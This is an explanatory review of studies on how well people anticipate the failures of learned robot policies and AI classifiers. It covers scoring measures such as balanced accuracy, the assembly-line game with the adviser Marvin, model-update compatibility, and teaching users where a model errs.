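# How well people predict when learned AI and robot policies will fail

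## What it means to predict a failure, and how predictions are scored

Failure prediction is a person's guess about whether an automated system will get a particular case or task wrong. It matters most where people supervise a machine whose behaviour nobody programmed by hand, such as when an operator watches a robot arm put cans of soup on a shelf. The arm runs on a learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from observations, such as camera images, learned from data or by trial and error. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such an arm in the lobby of a university building. It shelved the can most of the time, but it regularly failed. Sometimes the gripper hovered over the can or pushed into it, and sometimes the arm drove the can into the shelf or dropped it on the table.

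An operator who expects a drop can have a hand ready, but one who doesn't must notice that something is wrong, work out what the arm is doing and choose a response before the takeover, the moment at which a person assumes control. Human-factors researchers call this an automation surprise. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a survey of 200 airline pilots, defines it as a gap between expected and actual behaviour that the crew discovers only after noticing something strange. The pilots recalled the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Of the 176 who said how the surprise came to light, 89% had noticed it themselves, and an alerting system had warned only 7%. These figures leave out surprises that went unnoticed, since pilots could not report them. About 90% of the events never put the aircraft into an undesired state, so the crews usually had time to work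 out what was happening, whereas an operator has very little time when a gripper is losing its hold on a can.

Research on automated cars gives a rough idea of how much readiness helps. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found shorter takeover times among drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and among drivers who got a request by sound or vibration rather than a visual request or none. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times. But it also linked shorter times with harsher acceleration, more wandering in the lane and a moderate rise in crashes. Watching the road is also not enough if the driver sees the hazard but expects the car to deal with it.

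What an operator expects depends on a mental model, which *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) describes as a person's beliefs about an AI system and expectations about what will happen in working with it. To foresee failures, the operator relies mainly on a picture of the error boundary, which separates the situations a system handles correctly from those in which it errs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) points out that a person whose picture doesn't match the boundary may trust the system when it is wrong or override it when it is right. At the shelf, the operator lets the can fall in the first case and stops an attempt that would have worked in the second. If needless stops are frequent enough, the robot saves the operator no work.

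### Four things people have to predict

Experiments on foresight put quite different questions to their participants.

Some studies test action prediction, in which people predict a policy's next action. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants learned how a taxi robot behaves on a small grid, where it earns reward for delivering a package and for passing recharge stations and loses reward for driving through mud. They then predicted its moves on grids they had not seen. Action prediction does not necessarily involve failure, because the taxi may be doing what its designers wanted. Wrong predictions matter most in a critical state, where the policy rates one action far above the alternatives.

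Other experiments ask people to predict the outcome of a whole task, such as whether a robot will get a vase onto a shelf. The usual aid is the task success rate, the share of attempts that a robot completes. It is the standard measure for robot foundation models, which are general-purpose learned models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions across many tasks. Sheidlower and colleagues use the vase example to show that the rate leaves out how the robot is likely to fail. An owner who sees a low rate knows to stay close, but only knows to be ready to catch the vase if told that the robot may drop it.

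A person may also have to describe the error boundary, meaning the kinds of cases in which errors occur, such as those with transparent objects or a cluttered table. This is probably the most useful thing to know before the robot starts, because the operator can keep those cases away from it.

Once the robot is moving, its supervisor has to judge when a run goes wrong. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore tunnels. Participants could intervene once per mission by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers built a failure point into each map and compared the time of each intervention with the moment when the robot had been stuck there for ten seconds.

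Someone who is good at one of these tasks may not be good at another. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes just short of a bowl. An observer who has seen this a few times can predict both the movement and the failed grasp, but cannot tell from outside whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or issued the closing command too early. Those two faults might cause failures in different future runs, so a correct prediction about this bowl is weak evidence that the observer can predict what will happen with the next object.

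Predicting a system's average performance is also different from predicting its weak spots. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had people estimate how many trivia questions an AI system or another person had answered correctly in each of 16 sets. Participants who saw the true scores adjusted their estimates within the first four to six sets. But across the experiment, people expected an AI system's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a human's. Somebody with that expectation can get the overall score about right and still not know that the system is poor at art history. Knowing where a system tends to fail is also different from judging whether it is failing at a given moment. An operator may know that narrow tunnels trap the robot and still have to judge, when it stops in one, whether it is stuck or about to back out.

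### Scoring the predictions

The most obvious score, the share of predictions that turn out right, is misleading when failures are much rarer than successes. Suppose a robot fails in 20 of 100 runs, so its base rate, or overall frequency of failure, is 20%. One operator predicts success every time. Another flags 30 runs as likely to fail, and 15 of them do. Those 15 are called hits, and the 15 flagged runs that succeed are called false alarms.

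| | Always predicts success | Flags 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 20 failures) | 0 (0%) | 15 (75%) |
| False alarms (of 80 good runs) | 0 (0%) | 15 (about 19%) |
| Good runs correctly passed | 80 | 65 |
| Predictions right overall | 80% | 80% |

The two operators have the same overall score, although one caught three quarters of the failures and the other caught none. The operator who flagged failures missed 15 fewer but raised 15 more false alarms, and so is more useful whenever a miss does more harm than a false alarm. A miss is clearly worse when the robot is holding a vase, but the comparison may be harder when each false alarm halts a production line.

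The comparison changes when the robot improves. Suppose failures drop from 20 in 100 to 5, and the flagging operator is still as good at telling failures from successes, with the same 75% hit rate and 19% false-alarm rate. That operator is now right about 81% of the time, compared with 95% for the one who always predicts success, and only about one in six flags is correct. A raw accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for always predicting success on the same trials.

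Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty when they built an automatic failure detector for robots in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of good runs correctly passed. Anyone who gives the same answer every time scores 50%, whatever the base rate. The operator who flags 30 runs scores about 78%.

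People can also answer with a probability. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often failures happen, so about 30% of the runs that an operator gives a 30% chance of failure should fail. But an operator can be perfectly calibrated without singling out any failures, by saying "20%" before every one of the 100 runs. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that an AI tool used at work can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if its reliability on the case at hand is hard to infer.

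None of these measures accounts for lead time, the interval between a person's prediction of failure and the last moment at which stepping in would help. If the operator predicts, two seconds before that moment, that the can will fall, but needs three seconds to take over, the prediction counts as a hit even though it came too late to prevent the drop.

To measure timing, researchers have to decide when a failure begins. Ahmed and colleagues compare each failed run with successful ones. They find the stage of the task that the failed run never reached, such as a secure grasp, and count the failure as starting at the step by which a set share of the successful runs had reached that stage. If the robot last dropped the object before then, the failure starts at that drop instead. The ten-second rule that Jiang and colleagues used is simpler, but it can't distinguish participants who foresaw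 the trap from those who only reacted to an earlier delay on the route, because both may step in well before the reference moment.

There is also a trade-off between predicting early and predicting accurately. Römer and colleagues point out that a predictor that waits until the final step will usually be accurate but useless, while one that flags every run at the start has a perfect detection time. To account for both, they give each hit a credit of one minus the fraction of the allotted time already gone, then average as before. If the operator with 15 hits makes those calls 30% of the way through, the score is (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.81) / 2, or about 0.67. If the same calls come at the last step, the score falls to 0.41, which is lower than the 0.5 for an operator who always predicts success.

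### Why learned policies are hard to anticipate

The manual for a conventional industrial arm gives its maximum load and reach, and the programmer who wrote a stopping rule can say when the arm will stop. For a learned policy, the boundary between the situations it handles and those where it fails is an unwritten by-product of training, and researchers find it by testing.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, by changing one aspect of the scene at a time. Performance fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting pose. New textures on the table and background did much less harm to most of the policies. A person could easily guess the reverse, because a strange tabletop is the change people notice. Two versions of one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, show this pattern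 and how it changes with training. Only the mixed version was trained on all four of the benchmark's task groups together.

| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA-OFT | Mixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| New background | 92.4 | 83.6 |
| New lighting | 85.8 | 91.6 |
| New camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| New starting pose | 37.2 | 30.6 |

The two versions differ by half a point on the original tasks. The mixed version gains almost six points under new lighting and loses almost nine under new backgrounds. If an operator who had learned where one version fails switched to the other, they would see nearly the same headline score, but their expectations about where it fails would be partly out of date.

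Some of the errors have no counterpart in human work. Fei and colleagues changed the target in an instruction, so that a policy trained to pick up the alphabet soup had to pick up the tomato sauce. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. Anyone who had watched such a robot fetch the soup on request would reasonably have concluded that it followed instructions. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a policy told to take "the middle bowl" took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle one in the row on the table. A single annotator attributed about half of the failing instructions for each of the two policies tested to misreadings of this sort.

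Newer policies have narrowed the gaps but not closed them. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one such policy succeeded on 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of 10,030 altered versions. Its success rate fell to 60.77% with changed starting poses and 65.67% with changed camera viewpoints, but stayed between 94% and 95% with new lighting and new backgrounds. Part of that spread comes from the test itself, because the categories differ in difficulty. Policies also differ in which changes hurt them most. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost little to background changes or sensor noise, but its success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. A new training method in *ΔWAM* (2026) brought its clearest gains under altered starting poses, reworded instructions and image noise, but the policy reached only 60.9% under camera shifts,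 almost 15 points behind the best competitor.

Language models show the same mismatch with human ideas of difficulty. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "jagged frontier", on which AI systems fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) documents this for leading models, several of which fail colour-identification problems that are straightforward for a person. The mismatch is only partial, however, as *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites evidence that people can often predict when and how an image classifier will go wrong. The software makes predictable errors with poor light, motion blur and half-hidden objects, but it also makes mistakes that look inexplicable.

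Part of the reason may be that the person and the machine have different information. Bansal and colleagues note that a doctor may know whether a patient takes the prescribed medicine, which the records lack, while the software has the latest test results. Cases that differ for the software can then look identical to the doctor, so the software's errors on them seem random. Similarly, when someone nudges the camera that a robot arm's policy relies on, every object shifts in the policy's image, although an operator beside the arm sees no change on the table.

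## Learning where a simulated classifier errs: the assembly-line game

A user who has the same information as an AI system still has to work out from a limited number of cases what its errors have in common. To find out when people manage this, Bansal and colleagues built a computer game around a simulated classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. They chose where the classifier would err and varied how complicated and how dependable the pattern of errors was.

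### The game and its payoffs

For an input x, a classifier h recommends an answer h(x). Its error boundary is a function that marks each recommendation as correct (T) or incorrect (F):

f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

The user's mental model is a similar function,

m : x′ → {T, F}

where x′ stands for the features that the user can see, and T marks the inputs on which the user trusts the classifier.

In the game, the player has to say whether each object on an assembly line is defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can see features such as shape, colour and size, while Marvin also has access to hidden ones, such as the object's contents. The player either accepts Marvin's answer or clicks "compute", which always produces the right answer but earns nothing.

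| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so nobody could become good at spotting defective objects. Players could earn money only by learning when Marvin errs. They knew the payoffs and Marvin's accuracy, which started at 80% (Bansal 2021, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*). At that accuracy, accepting everything earns nothing on average, because 80 gains of 4 cents cancel 20 losses of 16 cents. Computing everything also earns nothing, so a score well above zero is good evidence of learning. A player who knew the error boundary perfectly would make $3.20 over 100 objects.

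This design isolates how people learn the error boundary by leaving out motion, time pressure and expertise. An operator watching a robot arm has to decide while the can is moving and may fumble the takeover, whereas a player who chooses "compute" always succeeds. But an experienced operator may start with useful hunches about which objects are hard to grip, and the players had no such hunches about the classifier's errors.

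Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers per condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To remove spam, they dropped the bottom quarter of performers, about six people per condition. This can also exclude honest players who never found the pattern, since they can score as low as careless ones. The results therefore probably overstate how well people in general learn where the classifier errs.

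### Simple rules, long rules and many features

On average, the players who remained did learn. The gap between their earnings and what a player with perfect knowledge would have earned shrank over the rounds.

The researchers traced one worker's choices through a game of 100 rounds in which Marvin erred only on small circles. After accepting a wrong answer on a small red circle, the worker learned to override Marvin on small red circles, and at one stage apparently on red circles of any size. The worker then accepted three wrong answers on small blue circles before starting to override Marvin on those too. After one more loss, on a small red circle, the worker realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of the worker's wrong choices came before about round 45.

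Those five losses total 80 cents, which takes 20 correct acceptances to earn back. A player who knew that the rule combined two features could have worked it out from two of them. An error on a small red circle leaves three candidates: small and red, small and circular, or red and circular. An error on a small blue circle then rules out the two that involve red, leaving small and circular. The worker didn't know the rule's form, and had to remember earlier objects while new ones kept arriving. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a scratchpad recording the errors seen so far might help people cope with somewhat more complex boundaries. Another option is to describe the boundary to users directly, as other researchers have done with image and text models.

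The small-circle rule is a parsimonious error boundary, meaning one with a short description. The researchers wrote each error region as a logical formula. "Red and square" is a single conjunction of two conditions, or literals. "Red and square, or small and circular" is less parsimonious because it has two conjunctions. Different players got different but equivalent formulas, in case some colours or shapes were easier to notice than others. Over the last 50 rounds, players scored higher when the region had one conjunction than when it had two.

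Adding literals to a single conjunction also makes the formula longer, but it raised scores. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. Yet Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, summarise their findings as showing that boundaries with fewer literals are easier to learn. Both could be true. A narrower region may contain fewer objects, so players would encounter fewer errors and could score higher whether or not they had found the rule.

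Scores generally fell as the task's dimensionality (the number of features that describe each object) rose. The experiments used from two to seven visible features. If every feature has two values, three features allow 12 rules with two literals, and seven features allow 84. Most of the extra features are irrelevant to the errors, but the player can't tell which.

A player's score measures their mental model only indirectly, because it also depends on how much risk they will take. As a more direct check, workers in Bansal's study described when they thought Marvin was wrong, and the researchers graded these descriptions without looking at the scores. Workers with a correct description earned the most, those who were partly right earned less, and those who were wrong or unsure earned the least.

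People would be unlikely to guess from experience of human mistakes that an inspector has trouble with small circles. Anthis and colleagues tested whether such odd failures put people off, which is a separate question from whether people can learn the pattern. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool make ten attempts at drawing diagrams and fail one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly by which diagrams the tool had failed on, averaging 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones.

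The researchers' explanation is that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. That would fit the results of the assembly-line game, where participants could learn an arbitrary but simple rule. However, the average bid doesn't show whether participants bid less on the kind of diagram that the tool got wrong. They also responded weakly to the number of errors. Their bids were only 6 cents lower after five errors in ten than after one. For someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the observed rate, the value of using it would have dropped by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. Some of the participants' caution may have been about their own skill, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves.

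### When errors fall on both sides of the boundary

In the experiments on parsimony and dimensionality, Marvin erred on every object in the error region and on none outside it. Real systems' errors are rarely separated so cleanly, so Bansal and colleagues also varied stochasticity, the degree to which the region fails to separate errors from correct answers. They describe each condition with two numbers, the chance of an error outside the region and the chance of an error inside it. In the (0, 0.85) condition, for example, Marvin is always right outside the region and wrong on 85% of the objects inside it.

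If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns an average of 4p − 16(1 − p) cents, which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

| Condition | Average from accepting outside the region | Average from accepting inside it | Share of players choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +4 cents | −16 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| (0, 0.85) | +4 cents | −13 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| (0, 0.7) | +4 cents | −10 cents | Rose towards 100% |
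| (0.15, 0.85) | +1 cent | −13 cents | Stayed near 50% |

Players improved when Marvin erred only inside the region. When it also occasionally erred outside it, they hardly improved over 100 rounds, even though the researchers had already removed the lowest scorers. At face value, this is discouraging for anyone supervising a learned policy, which will sometimes fail even in conditions that suit it.

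But the payoffs weaken that conclusion. In the (0.15, 0.85) condition, the best strategy is still to accept outside the region and compute inside it, but accepting there earns an average of only 1 cent, with a 15% chance of losing 16. A player who weighs losses more than about 1.4 times as heavily as gains would rather compute every time. Such a player could know exactly where Marvin tends to err and still depart from the best strategy on every object outside the region.

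The feedback was also too noisy to correct them. A player would need more than 300 observations to distinguish an 85% success rate from the break-even rate of 80% with the usual statistical confidence, but the game had only 100 objects. If a fifth of the objects fell inside the region, a player who followed the best strategy from the start could expect 80 cents instead of $3.20. About one in seven such players would finish with nothing or a loss through bad luck. Computing does not improve the feedback much, because it earns zero whether Marvin was right or wrong. The player learns from it only by comparing the computed answer with Marvin's.

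Bansal also reports scores as a share of what the best strategy would have earned, and errors on both sides still lowered scores by far the most. This adjusts for the smaller prize, but not for its effect on people's effort or caution.

Still, weak incentives are probably not the whole explanation. If a fifth of the objects fall in the region, Marvin makes about 29 errors in 100 objects, and 12 of them lie outside it. About two in five errors therefore don't fit any simple rule, which makes the pattern harder to find however much money is at stake. The results don't show whether players missed the pattern or found it and decided the gamble wasn't worth taking. Paying people for their predictions would help distinguish the two. Anthis and colleagues did this, giving participants 10 cents for each correct guess about whether the diagram tool would succeed.

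In the milder (0, 0.7) noise condition, Bansal and colleagues note clearly more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half the players trusted it. They take this as a sign that noise made it harder to trust Marvin and to learn the boundary. But in that condition Marvin is right on 30% of the objects inside the region, and a player who has learned the boundary will compute on those too, so some of the apparent distrust may be good judgement.

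Robot policies probably fall between these conditions. The robot policy OpenVLA-OFT, for example, failed on about 3% of its original tasks and 63% of those with a new starting pose. It failed on both kinds of task, but its errors were much less evenly spread than the classifier's were in the condition where players failed. An operator who watched the policy for long enough could plausibly learn to distrust it when the starting pose was unfamiliar, provided they noticed that the pose had changed.

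The payoffs can also be used to calculate how much predictability is worth. A player who knows that an 80% accurate adviser errs only on small circles earns $3.20 per 100 objects. If an adviser's errors are random, the player can do no better than accept everything, which earns $1 at 85% accuracy. That adviser would have to be 96% accurate for the player to earn $3.20. This supports Bansal and colleagues' advice that developers should sometimes give up a little accuracy for a cleaner error boundary. Exactly how much accuracy is worth giving up depends on the game's harsh penalty and its flawless fallback.

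### When the classifier changes

A player's knowledge of the boundary is useful only while the boundary stays the same. Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has found a diagnostic model most helpful with older patients. An update raises the model's overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces new errors on older patients. Suppose the doctor checks the model's answers for younger patients and accepts them for older ones. If all the errors were on younger patients before the update and all are on older patients after it, the doctor goes from catching all 50 errors per 1,000 cases to missing all 20.

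To test this, Bansal and colleagues extended the assembly-line game to 150 objects and updated Marvin at the 75th, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. The error boundary stayed the same for one group. A second group got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For instance, if Marvin had erred on blue squares, it might now err only on small blue squares. Players who kept computing for every blue square missed a few easy gains but lost nothing. The third group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin err on objects it had previously got right.

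The compatible update improved the team's score. After the incompatible update, players accepted Marvin's wrong answers on objects where they had learned to trust it, and the score fell below the level expected without an update. Their performance stabilised once they had learned the new boundary. The comparison with no update is less reliable than the comparison between groups, because nobody played 150 rounds with an unchanged Marvin. Bansal explains that the researchers extrapolated from the earlier experiments, assuming that players had nothing left to learn by round 75.

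The payoffs also weighed heavily against the incompatible update. Five percentage points of extra accuracy over the remaining 75 objects are worth about 15 cents to a player with perfect knowledge, while a single wrong acceptance costs 16. Almost any relearning would therefore cancel out the benefit, although the update would eventually pay off in a long enough game. The experiment does establish that better accuracy does not protect users from a period of costly surprises after an update.

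Ordinary retraining seems likely to cause such surprises. Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility score as the share of cases the old classifier got right that the new one also gets right. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The new classifiers performed better in every test, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Multiplying the training data by 25 is an unusually large update, so smaller ones may well cause fewer surprises.

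Developers can reduce the disruption by changing what the new classifier minimises in training. The usual quantity is a loss L, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right answers. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

L_c = L + λ_c · D

Here D is the new classifier's loss on only the examples that the old classifier got right, and λ_c sets how much weight that loss gets. In the tests, a moderate penalty improved compatibility and lowered performance only slightly, but high compatibility could require a noticeable drop in performance.

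Marvin's players lost money when the boundary moved, so they could tell that something was wrong. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice a change of model without such a signal. Its 252 participants looked for matches to American Civil War portraits among the results of a face-recognition search. In each of eight trials, the software used either a model from 2017 or a much more accurate one from 2021, chosen at random. From the second trial on, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous trial.

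Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time. When it had changed, 56.98% said so, but so did 61.62% of those who saw the same model again. These figures imply that the model changed in about 56% of the comparisons, so always answering "changed" would have been more accurate. The task was difficult partly because the portrait usually changed too, and some portraits are harder to match than others. The number of results on the screen was a strong clue, since the older model returned 378 on average and the newer one 20, but it had no significant effect on whether participants told the models apart. They relied mainly on how accurate the matches seemed.

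## Telling people where an image or text model fails

The players in the assembly-line game had to discover Marvin's errors themselves. Developers who already know where a model goes wrong can save users that work by telling them. How much this helps depends partly on how well people predict a real model's failures without being told.

### Guessing when a model will misread a picture

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, measured this with a visual question-answering model they called Vicki, which takes a photograph and a question about it and picks one of 1,000 possible answers. Vicki answered about 62% of the questions in a standard test correctly, which was competitive at the time, while people answered 83% correctly.

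Many of Vicki's errors followed patterns. When asked about the colour of a small object, Vicki often gave the main colour of the whole picture. It had no way of counting, so it often answered "2" to questions that began "How many". It also had to answer questions that made no sense for the picture, and gave the colour of the grass in photographs with no grass.

In the first experiment, 88 people recruited through Mechanical Turk saw 1,000 pairs of pictures and questions and predicted whether Vicki would answer each question correctly. They knew only that Vicki was an AI trained to answer questions about images. Their predictions were correct 59.9% of the time, slightly less than the 61.5% they would have scored by always predicting success. Their balanced accuracy was 54.2%, where 50% means no skill. These figures imply that participants predicted failure for about 30% of the questions Vicki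 got wrong and 21% of those it got right. They were too optimistic, predicting success 75% of the time, and they often expected Vicki to get counting questions right.

The researchers then tested whether practice helped. Each participant saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 pictures. For the first 50, some participants found out after each prediction what Vicki had done. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test. Other participants did a harder task, predicting Vicki's exact answer.

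| Correct predictions | Will Vicki be right? | What will Vicki answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction every time | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

For the exact answers, the first row uses Vicki's most common answer to each question. Learning Vicki's habits probably also helps people predict its failures. For example, Vicki usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", so people who notice this can expect a mistake when the picture shows rain.

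The gain of 13 percentage points is large, but the 2017 experiment had only 28 participants across both tasks, with and without feedback. They also practised on the same question they were tested on, which makes a pattern much easier to find than in a mixture of questions. Anecdotally, a researcher who worked on visual question answering scored 80% on a shorter version without feedback, while a computer-vision researcher from outside that specialty scored 60%.

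To make the patterns more obvious, the researchers had some participants practise on groups of 4 to 16 pictures to which Vicki had given the same answer. During practice, these participants guessed the shared answer 68.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for people who practised on single pictures. When everyone was tested on single pictures, those who had practised on groups scored 41.6%, against 51.1% for the others. The researchers suggest that looking for what the pictures had in common kept people from learning how Vicki responded to the details of each one.

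Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues found in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) that explanations of Vicki's answers made no significant difference to either kind of prediction, with or without feedback. Some participants saw bars showing Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers, but not the answers themselves. Others saw attention maps, which highlight the parts of the picture and the words of the question that the model weighted most heavily. A third group saw Grad-CAM heat maps, which mark the regions of the picture that most influenced the model's answer.

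The confidence bars may have contained too little information. A program trained to predict Vicki's failures from its top five confidence scores was right 61.4% of the time, only three points better than always predicting success. The Grad-CAM maps were more informative, since a program that used them together with the question reached 73.1%. But these programs learned from tens of thousands of examples, while people had 50. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. One participant said Vicki could look at the right spot and still guess wrong. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit because each condition had so few people.

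### Naming the weak spots

A developer can tell people how often the model is wrong on a certain kind of case, instead of explaining an answer. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such statements behaviour descriptions. A typical description in their experiments told participants that the model was 20% accurate on a given type of case.

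The researchers tested the idea with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's suggestions, and 25 also saw descriptions of the AI's behaviour. Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could choose its errors in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases from one group where it was weak and one of five from another. Participants were told that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the 30 cases.

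| Task | Weak groups | Overall accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone | Effect of descriptions on the weak groups, compared with AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
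| Birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | About 8 points higher | More accurate on woodpeckers |

A description of an AI's failures is useful when people already know enough to correct the AI and need only a reason to do so, as in the woodpecker task. People working alone could tell the two species apart fairly well, but those who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse because they tended to accept its mistakes. Adding the descriptions brought accuracy back up.

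People working alone got about 90% of the satellite images right, and Cabrera and colleagues think people could see the AI's errors without being prompted. With the hotel reviews, people working alone chose correctly between two answers only 56% of the time, so when they were warned that the AI was probably wrong, they had little idea what to do instead.

In principle, though, participants could have used the warning alone to improve on the AI's answers. A review is either genuine or fake, so an AI that is right 20% of the time is useful to anyone who reverses its answers. Reversing all ten suggestions in the weak groups would have given seven correct answers, compared with three from accepting them all. Participants evidently did not do this consistently. They may not have believed the figures, or may have been reluctant to call a review fake when it looked genuine to them.

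The overall benefit of the descriptions is less certain than it may appear from the table. Both significant gains are relative to people who had no AI. People with descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the suggestions in any of the three tasks.

Part of the improvement also came, unexpectedly, from the ordinary cases, where the AI was nearly always right. People who saw descriptions of the weak groups tended to rely on it more in these cases. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the AI seems more dependable to people once its errors are confined to known groups. The added reliance helps if the list of weak groups is complete, but if the developers have missed one, it could make the AI's errors on that group more harmful.

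Participants also had help that many users would lack. The description appeared on the screen whenever a case from a weak group came up, so they didn't have to remember or recognise the groups. This makes the descriptions more like live warnings than operator training, and live warnings work only if software can identify the risky cases as they arise.

### Teaching with selected examples

The alternative is to teach people where the AI fails before they start work, which researchers call onboarding. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) assumes that people start with a habit of relying on an AI in some cases and not others, and that they apply the lesson of each example they see to cases that look similar. The teacher therefore chooses examples from groups of similar cases where the habit misleads people.

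Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated more of the process. Their method has five steps:

1. People do the task without the AI and then with it. The researchers record their answers and when they rely on the AI.
2. Software converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together. It then searches for regions where one piece of advice, either "use the AI" or "ignore it", would improve on people's habits.
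3. A language model describes each region in words. The software looks for a case outside the region that fits the description too well and a case inside that fits it badly, and the language model revises the description to deal with both.
4. The learner tries an example from the region and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the advice, the success rates of people and of the AI in that region, and more examples. Learners repeat any lesson they got wrong.
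5. The learner works on new cases without feedback.

In the second step, the software scores a region N by its gain:

G(N) = Σ (loss from following the habit − loss from following the advice)

The sum runs over the cases in the region, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If people make 30 errors in a region by following their habit and would make 18 by following the advice, the gain is 12. The software also limits the size of each region and can require that the same advice be right for most cases in it, because a rule with many exceptions is hard to teach.

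The revisions in the third step can matter a great deal. One region consisted of pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the darkness and the weather, but not that the road was empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the language model was given a counterexample of a busy city street, it added the lack of traffic to its description.

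The 2021 experiment used an earlier version of the lessons. Participants saw two contrasting examples from near the edge of the region, along with the region's most typical words, and wrote down the lesson themselves. They answered questions about Wikipedia passages with a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. After nine lessons, they answered 15 questions and could let the AI answer any of them, without seeing its answer first.

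The 50 people who had the lessons averaged 58.2 on a 100-point measure of how closely an answer's words match the correct answer's. Another 50 without lessons averaged 57.6. This comparison somewhat favors the group without lessons, because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Only 25 of the 50 taught participants wrote down the right lessons, such as that the AI was bad at a particular topic. They averaged 62.8, and the other 25 averaged 53.5. Some of this gap may arise because careful readers would probably do better at both the lessons and the questions. Only 14 of 50 found the right lessons when the examples were chosen by LIME, an existing explanation method, and shown without the contrasting examples.

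Even people who had understood the lessons did not use them very well. The AI scored 53.4 on the questions they handed to it, compared with the 46.7 it would have scored on questions chosen at random. Perhaps they had trouble recognising which topic a question belonged to. They may also have handed over questions they couldn't answer themselves, which is sensible even when the AI is likely to fail. Their advantage over people who had drawn the wrong lessons came mainly from the questions they kept, on which they scored 73.9 and the others scored 60.6.

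The 2023 experiment used a real image-recognition model. About 50 people in each condition looked at 20 blurred road scenes and decided whether each one contained a traffic light.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| Person alone | 78.5% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| Person with AI, after full lessons | 82.6% |
| Person with AI, after practice with feedback but no descriptions | 80.4% |
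| Person with AI and on-screen advice, no lessons | 81.4% |
| Person with AI and on-screen advice, after full lessons | 79.9% |

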